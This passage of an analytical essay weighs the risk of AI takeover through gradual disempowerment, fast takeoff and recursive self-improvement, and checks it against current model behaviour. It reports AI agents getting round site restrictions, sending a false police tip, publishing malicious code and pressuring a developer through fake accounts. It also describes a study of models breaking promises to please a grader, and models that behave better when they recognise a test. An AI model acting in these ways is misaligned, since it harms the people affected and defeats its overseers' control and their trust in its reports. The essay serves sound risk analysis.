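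He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. This may not be an increase, since 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. If nobody slows down, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and the takeover risk at significantly above 10%. If all of that risk comes through superintelligence, his estimates imply a more than 30% chance of takeover given superintelligence.

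So these figures mostly measure the risk with an intelligence explosion, and it would be a mistake to quote them as estimates of the risk from gradual automation. They are consistent with the 2019 essay, which said that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Christiano has become more worried about speed, but according to Astral Codex Ten, he already gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance when he was the best-known defender of a slow one.

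### When institutions stop needing people

Christiano's slow failures start with AI systems that pursue the wrong targets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any overtly hostile AI or single transformative advance.

The argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people partly because of elections, laws and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture also depends on people to pass on the stories and beliefs they find worthwhile. If AI takes over the work, the policing and much of the storytelling, refusing to cooperate has much less effect. A long general strike would ruin a government that raises 80% of its revenue from wages. If 80% came from data centers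 instead, the same strike would threaten only a fifth of its budget.

People could lose control gradually without anyone intending it. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so competition pushes other companies to do the same. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what companies make, and governments have less reason to listen to them. AI-written news and entertainment might then make the new arrangement seem natural. Each change makes the others harder to resist, so people cannot count on the state to protect them from the market, or on the market to protect them from the state.

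Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of them can pay soldiers and officials without taxing their citizens much, and many are autocracies. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when oil companies arrived, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state no longer needs its citizens' money. Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army, as every democracy so far has, so we don't know whether democracy would survive if the state didn't need them for that work either.

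Ownership is only worth something if a state enforces it and the owner understands what is going on, so people could lose control even if they still owned the companies and had the votes. In Christiano's whimper, investors still own their shares, but advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people steadily lose power. The objection is fair, because advanced chips depend on long supply chains that a society with mass poverty and failing institutions might not be able to keep running. The decline could stall, but that would not necessarily restore what people had already lost.

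In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) provides terms for the wider distinction. A risk is *decisive* if catastrophe would come in one sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, and *accumulative* if smaller harms would build up until they pass some critical threshold. People usually treat these smaller harms as AI ethics problems, not as threats to humanity's existence.

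Some invented numbers show how accumulated harms could matter. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a major shock, such as a war or a pandemic, and society fails to recover from 1 in 100 of these shocks. The chance of collapse over 30 years is about 3%. Now suppose years of disinformation, unreliable software and lost jobs have weakened society so much that it fails to recover from 1 in 10. That chance rises to 26%, even though none of those harms could have destroyed society by itself. Kulveit's mechanism doesn't need a collapse, since people could become powerless in a society that continues to run smoothly.

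### Which of these count as hostile AGI

A useful test for hostility in the slow scenarios is to ask what the AI systems would do if people seriously tried to take back control.

| Scenario | What happens when people try to take control back | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The whimper in *What failure looks like*, at an early stage | The systems accept correction, but people keep choosing poor measures | Harm without an enemy |
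| The whimper, at a late stage | The systems oppose repairs that would interfere with their targets | Hostile AGI, if they are general enough |
| The bang | The systems resist, having behaved well until then | Hostile AGI |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The systems might obey, but companies and governments never give the order | Harm without an enemy |
| Accumulative risk | It depends on the harm, and many of the harms don't require AGI | Usually harm without an enemy |

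*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports the "without an enemy" label, since it classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In the pathway it describes, AI pushes people out of their jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Making one model safer would do little about that, so the remedies have to come later in the pathway, such as ensuring that people have an income.

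Some cases are hard to classify. When a company's AI lobbies against a regulation because its owners asked it to, the conflict is between the owners and the public, but the AI is hostile if it would keep lobbying after the owners told it to stop. The mild tone of Christiano's essay can also mislead. One commenter complained that it had given readers, including a Vox writer, the impression that no robot armies would be involved, although influence-seeking systems would eventually control military force.

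Mixing the categories inflates the estimate. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He added 9% for extinction from other causes during the upheaval around powerful AI, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. The 46% total matters to someone deciding how cautiously to develop AI, but quoting it as the risk from hostile AGI would more than double Christiano's figure for takeover.

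### The case that slowness makes the danger manageable

If people lose control of AI gradually, they may have time to stop the loss. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broad version of this case in *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they treat AI as a technology that people can control in much the same way as earlier ones. In later slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

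Inventing a technology is much quicker than reorganizing society around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. AI systems might improve every few months while hospitals, courts and armies adopt them much more slowly. In the meantime, mistakes happen where they do limited damage, insurers and regulators learn from them, and defenders get the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. On catastrophic risks, Narayanan says "we have work to do but we're on track".

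This optimism about time is justified only if people learn faster than the technology changes. Suppose AI systems have 100 dangerous flaws and people find and fix half of the remaining ones every year. After ten years, there is about a 90% chance that none is left. But if each year's new systems add 50 new flaws, the number stays at about 100 indefinitely.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to build AI that would make such learning easier. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. To plan a city, people could ask one service for designs, another for costs and a third for likely dangers, and then choose for themselves. Together, such services might do anything an AGI could, including research on better services, without any of them having long-term goals of its own. If Drexler is right,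 even fast recursive self-improvement need not produce a hostile agent.

Developers have only partly followed this path. Customers find agents that pursue goals over long periods useful, so companies now run them. Christiano also thought that influence-seeking could arise across an economy of interacting programs, not just inside one computer. Drexler's proposal does little about gradual disempowerment, because institutions might stop needing people in a world full of cheap, obedient services.

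In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's case more directly. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that progress has strict speed limits, and it doesn't think controlling AI is enough if the AI's goals are wrong. At least one kind of adoption has been quick, given how much of its research Anthropic handed to AI between March and August 2026. Slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent an intelligence explosion at a company like that. Slow adoption is better evidence against gradual disempowerment, which has to spread through all of society.

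Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A person could accept their median and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10%.

### Why warnings may not be enough

Time only helps if people see the warnings and act on them. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that people will do so also apply here. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see medium-sized ones. Voters and officials would then have no clear reason to pay for expensive precautions until there was a failure too large to survive.

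A failure may also be hard to interpret. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano imagined a government trying to shut down an AI that was resisting control. The AI could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting aims against each other. An ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing it. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to recognize because there would be no incident.

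A clear warning can change a company's behavior, but it still has to compete with other interests, including rivalry between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Within weeks, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless said that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

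The optimists' case would be stronger if fixes that work on today's models kept working on much more capable ones, because that would mean errors are showing up early enough to be useful. It would also be stronger if governments stayed responsive to citizens while relying less on wage taxes for revenue, or if organizations gave AI more authority only after a long record of good performance. Fixes that only teach systems to hide a fault would support the other side, as would officials who openly acknowledge a danger but refuse to act before their rivals do. A long run of small, well-handled failures would not support either side much, because we would also expect one in Christiano's scenario.

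A better test would be for a hospital or tax office to run without its AI systems for a week every year and record what stopped working. If the exercise became harder each time, or if managers began to refuse it because of the cost, people would be losing the ability to take back control, even if every system had followed its instructions exactly.

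## Check the argument against how current systems behave

A test like that would take years to give results, but the behavior of today's AI systems already provides some evidence. None of these systems was produced by an intelligence explosion, so their behavior is relevant to the version of the argument that doesn't require one. That version depends on AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, seeking power and being able to gain it. Assessors can easily misread the evidence by treating a workaround as a desire for power, assuming that systems behave in use as they do in a staged test, or taking the absence of catastrophe as a sign of good goals.

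### Workarounds and the wish for power

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, during tests and in the company's own work. It sorts the cases into four groups: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, reached data that a site had restricted, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't show how often Claude does so in general, because a report on unintended actions leaves out the times when Claude stopped at a restriction.

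*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic says this and the other cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

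These cases strongly support Krakovna's point that systems do what people ask for, which may not be what people want, though few people disputed it. They weakly support Carlsmith's third premise, that it is much harder to build systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways than systems that merely look safe enough to deploy. Anthropic has strong reasons to prevent this behavior and has not managed to, but the faults were minor and may be easy to fix.

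They say almost nothing about whether Claude seeks power. A false murder tip gains it nothing, and a model that only wants to finish its task will also work around restrictions. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model seeks power, and that a power-seeking model would produce such a record with 90% probability and a merely persistent one with 80%. After seeing the record, the assessor should raise the 10% to

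(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 11%.

More serious incidents came to light earlier in the year. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the process, it looked online for money to pay for something it needed.

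The search for money is a small example of instrumental convergence, since an agent with an ordinary task sought a resource because it would help. But the assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It attributed the behavior to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep going even when this could cause harm, and to a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The incident therefore gives moderate support to the claim that most goals give an agent some reason to seek resources, but little support to the claim that today's models would keep accumulating them. To do that, a model would need goals that outlast its task, or a task so large that taking control would help complete it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence on coordination.

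### Pleasing the grader

Christiano was alarmed partly because developers train AI agents to maximize reward. In this training, called reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and whatever behavior scored well is strengthened. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior will be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

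*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model sides with its grader or with others, such as users, when their preferences conflict. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs about those preferences. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code. If 70% of the first copy's programs used double quotation marks and only 30% of the second's did, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would produce a negative gap.

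The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it less likely that documents simply swayed the later versions more easily.

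Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
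| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those runs would have called the model honest. A separate test on falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

This is strong evidence for Krakovna's claim that a system can understand what people want without adopting it. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then broke its promise anyway. The result also moderately supports Carlsmith's third premise, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader can score as well as one with the right goals and will look just as attractive to deploy. The support is only moderate because the trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and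 the models had not had the safety training that companies add before release. The effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two models before and after they learned to cheat on coding tests, and found that the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for one but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

The experiment is less informative about whether models seek power. A model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid retraining and gain influence later. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, and only a model with the second resembles the systems in Christiano's "bang". A model that pursues approval for its own sake could still become dangerous if it were able to seize control of the grading.

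### Staged tests and ordinary use

Højmark and colleagues planted the beliefs through training partly because capable models notice when someone is testing them. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between the grader and users, took it for a test and sided with the users. A model can therefore do well in a staged test because it has good goals, or only because it guessed what the examiner wanted to see.

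Bad results are also hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic have put leading models into invented scenarios in which some of them took harmful actions involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Their July 2026 case studies include agents that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human coworker. These findings are more directly relevant to power-seeking than anything Claude did on government websites. But researchers design such scenarios to elicit bad behavior, and a model that recognizes a scenario as fiction may act as a character in it would. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but again this could mean either that the models have better goals or that they are better at recognizing the test.

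Rates from tests can also mislead. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, largely from testing and training, and found four incidents of that severity. Yet when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Both figures can be right, because few of the records would have involved a comparable situation, while every simulated run did. An assessor therefore needs to know how often such situations arise in use. If a company's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one task in a million involved such a situation, a model that took the harmful action in 30% of those cases would do so about 30 times a day.

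In Anthropic's recreations of these incidents, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions at a rate of roughly 30%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in reality. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. In July Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value, and in September it said that it should not have. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

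Some tests of AI models have harmed real people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate, about one in five, applies only to hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from awareness of the test. Until that is settled, the improvement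 is weak evidence of better goals.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

### The absence of catastrophe

Nothing AI systems have done so far comes near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from misalignment in its models is low. It covers the models that existed on July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall.

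METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

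METR's reason will weaken as models improve, because it concerns only one factor in a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous goals) × P(catastrophe | dangerous goals).

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having dangerous goals, and a model with such goals has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.02%. If later models are capable enough that the 0.1% rises to 30%, the risk becomes 6%, 300 times as high, even though the models' goals are no worse. In Carlsmith's terms, METR's finding is fairly strong evidence that premises 4 and 5 were false of the models of July 2026. It is almost no evidence against premise 3, and it cannot be extended to the models of 2028.

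The evidence about models' goals also depends on their limited ability. In its report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs of it. In several later claims, it treats the lack of signs of hidden misalignment as evidence that there is none, which is sound only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic concedes that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

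The same reasoning shows why a lack of catastrophes is poor evidence of good goals. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's goals are equally likely to be good or dangerous. If a dangerous model would have had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by now, the absence of one raises the probability of good goals from 50% to just 50.3%. If a dangerous model would have had a 50% chance, the probability rises to 67%. The absence of catastrophes is much stronger evidence once models are capable of terrible damage, but by then it is reckless to wait and see what happens. Even then, a dangerous model waiting for a better opportunity would not yet have caused a catastrophe either.

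Better evidence comes from models that stopped when they could have continued. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, but it kept going in most of the reruns from points in the same record. Claude Opus 4.7 proceeded with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. These results suggest that training has given the models some of the right goals but has not made them reliable.

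Assessments of what AI systems can do go out of date. In 2025 Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026 Anthropic was calling the risk from misalignment low, a slightly weaker assurance, though the two reports measure slightly different things. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

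Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. Such a discontinuity could invalidate METR's reassurance without an intelligence explosion. If progress is smoother, how long the reassurance lasts depends on the pace. METR's October review appeared about three months after the date it covers. If ability doubles every two years, models improve by about 9% in that time, and the review is still roughly current when it appears. If ability doubles every month, the newest models are by then eight times as capable as the ones the review describes.

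## Model whether AI research can feed on itself

Whether AI ability could ever double every month depends largely on what happens once AI systems do the research that improves them. Better systems can do more research, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find. Most recent studies model these two effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe economic growth.

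### The standard model

In the form that Ord uses, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the level of technology. Here it is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the rate at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labor.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
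- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, the same amount of research brings smaller percentage gains as *A* rises.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes each doubling of *A* take longer than the one before. Economies have kept growing steadily by adding researchers.

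AI changes the calculation because *A* also determines how many researchers there are. Suppose a company has computing power *C* and AI does all its research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so L = CA. (Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists multiplied in a similar way as hardware got cheaper.) Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

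dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If *C* stays fixed, progress speeds up when the exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above 1. This happens when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers from each doubling outweigh the extra difficulty.

The letter *r* stands for different quantities in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Both have a threshold at 1, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns are 1.5.

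### A loop that speeds up and a loop that slows down

With those values, each doubling takes 2^(0.4−0.6) = 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the next two take about 5.2 and 4.5 months, and the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that point, where the model's efficiency becomes infinite. Most of the growth comes near the end. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 35 months, compared with 60 at the original pace.

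If β is 0.75 instead, ideas get harder to find more quickly and the returns fall to 0.8. Each doubling then takes 11% longer than the last. Efficiency still rises forever, but ten doublings take about 100 months.

The returns show whether the loop speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, the returns are again 1.5, but the asymptote comes after 29 months instead of 46.

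Both examples start at a pace of one doubling every six months. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that human researchers were already improving AI software at about this pace. Full automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that one researcher's daily work takes about 500,000. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands.

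Putting that jump straight into Jones's equation gives absurd results. If *L* rises 10,000-fold and λ is 0.6, progress becomes 250 times as fast, and a doubling takes less than a day. Eth and Davidson guess that a doubling would take a month or two. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that the equation puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, although some discoveries must come in sequence and experiments take time to finish. Economists also developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and here the inputs would grow by orders of magnitude.

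### Estimates of the returns

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives returns of 4. They advise being especially cautious about that figure and rely more on estimates by the research group Epoch AI for specific fields, especially computer vision, the closest of these to modern AI.

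| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |

These figures leave out abilities that earlier systems lacked, as well as some improvements, such as better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. Eth and Davidson think including either could as much as double the estimated returns, so their best guess is roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers found past improvements while their computing power was growing fast, whereas it would be fixed in a software explosion. Both adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

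Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns in three fields by counting published papers. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest returns, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extended below 1. However, counting papers in one field misses ideas from others. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision.

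Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring the inputs at OpenAI directly. After ChatGPT's release, the company's computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so the returns come to 0.96, around half the estimate from counting papers. This method leaves out academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly, so 0.96 may be too low. The choice of how to measure research can therefore determine whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold of 1.

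Chan and colleagues averaged the parameters from the paper counts and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows the process, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas adding people usually brings diminishing returns because they get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep the overall returns the same, a tenfold speedup takes about 23 months, which is still fast. The difference shows how much the date depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well.

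Other sectors could strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models how discoveries in one field affect another and how economic growth affects research budgets. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. This result depends on a model that includes far more than software.

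### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the computing power that trains the final models, and a shortage for any of the three uses could slow the self-improvement loop. The dispute is mostly about experiments, such as how much another million AI researchers would help a lab that already has a million but only has enough chips for a hundred experiments.

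Economists would answer with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing, a lab minimizing its costs will use about 2^σ times as much computing per researcher. If σ is 0, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, so it keeps the same amount of computing per researcher.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what a loop needs to keep speeding up with a fixed stock of computers. In Jones's symbols, the conditions are as follows.

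| Elasticity σ | What the loop needs |
|---|---|
| Above 1: thinking can replace experiments | λ > β, as in the standard model |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research |
| Below 1: experiments limit what thinking can achieve | β < 0, so that ideas get *easier* to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. The middle condition is also demanding. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, the returns fall to a third of their value, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates based on paper counts drop to between 0.4 and 0.6.

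Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from changes in the mix of staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, so the loop could run. They also estimated σ using the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its leading models, and got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

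The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. As they point out, this in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating the price of computing differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

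Critics of the bottleneck argument reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, neither limits the other, and the condition is again λ > β. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this saving is offset because the leading AI models grow too. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient, so an experiment that needed 1,000 chips now needs 100. The lab can also train a model equivalent to one ten times as large, and testing ideas at that new scale takes 1,000 chips again. The two sides therefore disagree about whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

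Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Researchers could then run many more experiments, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a *fixed* advantage does not change the condition for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments, first at a thousandth of the full scale, then at a ten-thousandth, and so on.

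Even a real bottleneck could allow a large temporary speedup. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which thinking and computing start with equal weight and σ is 0.83. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would then multiply research effort by about 30. If σ is 0.71, the limit is less than 6.

With a limit of 32, progress in the first example above (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) would at first become 32^0.6 = 8 times as fast, so a six-month doubling would take three weeks. Effort could not grow any further, so each later doubling would take 32% longer than the last. Software would still double seven times in 14 months, which would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. Scarce computing power is the best objection to a loop that keeps accelerating, but it does not rule out a burst like this one.

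### Generation time

A training run takes time, however much computing power is available. Jones's equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain went straight back into research. Ord's paper shows how much that assumption matters.

In Ord's version, the loop runs in separate rounds. Let *A_n* be ability after *n* rounds, Δ*A_n* the gain made in the round after that, and *T_n* the generation time of round *n*. The singularity theorem states that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

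ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement to fit into a finite time, and their gains to add up to more than any limit. Suppose the first round takes a year and round *n* takes 1/*n* years. A million rounds take only about 14 years, but infinitely many take forever, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If round *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and even shrinking gains can produce a singularity if their sum has no limit.

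If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce, ability can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months and increases ability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million within 15 months. The corresponding continuous equation, with one generation as its unit of time, reaches infinity after three months. An asymptote in a continuous model may therefore result from ignoring the delay between generations.

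AI might also shorten the rounds. Eth and Davidson suggest that a lab whose training became 30 times as efficient could use a factor of 3 to shorten its training runs and the remaining factor of 10 to build a more powerful model. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way before reaching a minimum. For example, rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but soon stops helping if the model itself never changes.

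Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortened each round of research. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off near some limit on what the technology can do. During the second phase, monthly growth might rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%, which would look like the approach to a vertical asymptote but would not imply one.

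Returns above 1 over the past decade are some evidence that a loop would speed up. They can't establish whether ability would go to infinity, because under the theorem that depends on returns and generation times at levels nobody has observed. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even the finite part of such a curve would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis requires ability to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, which is unusual for any process, and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence to expect this.

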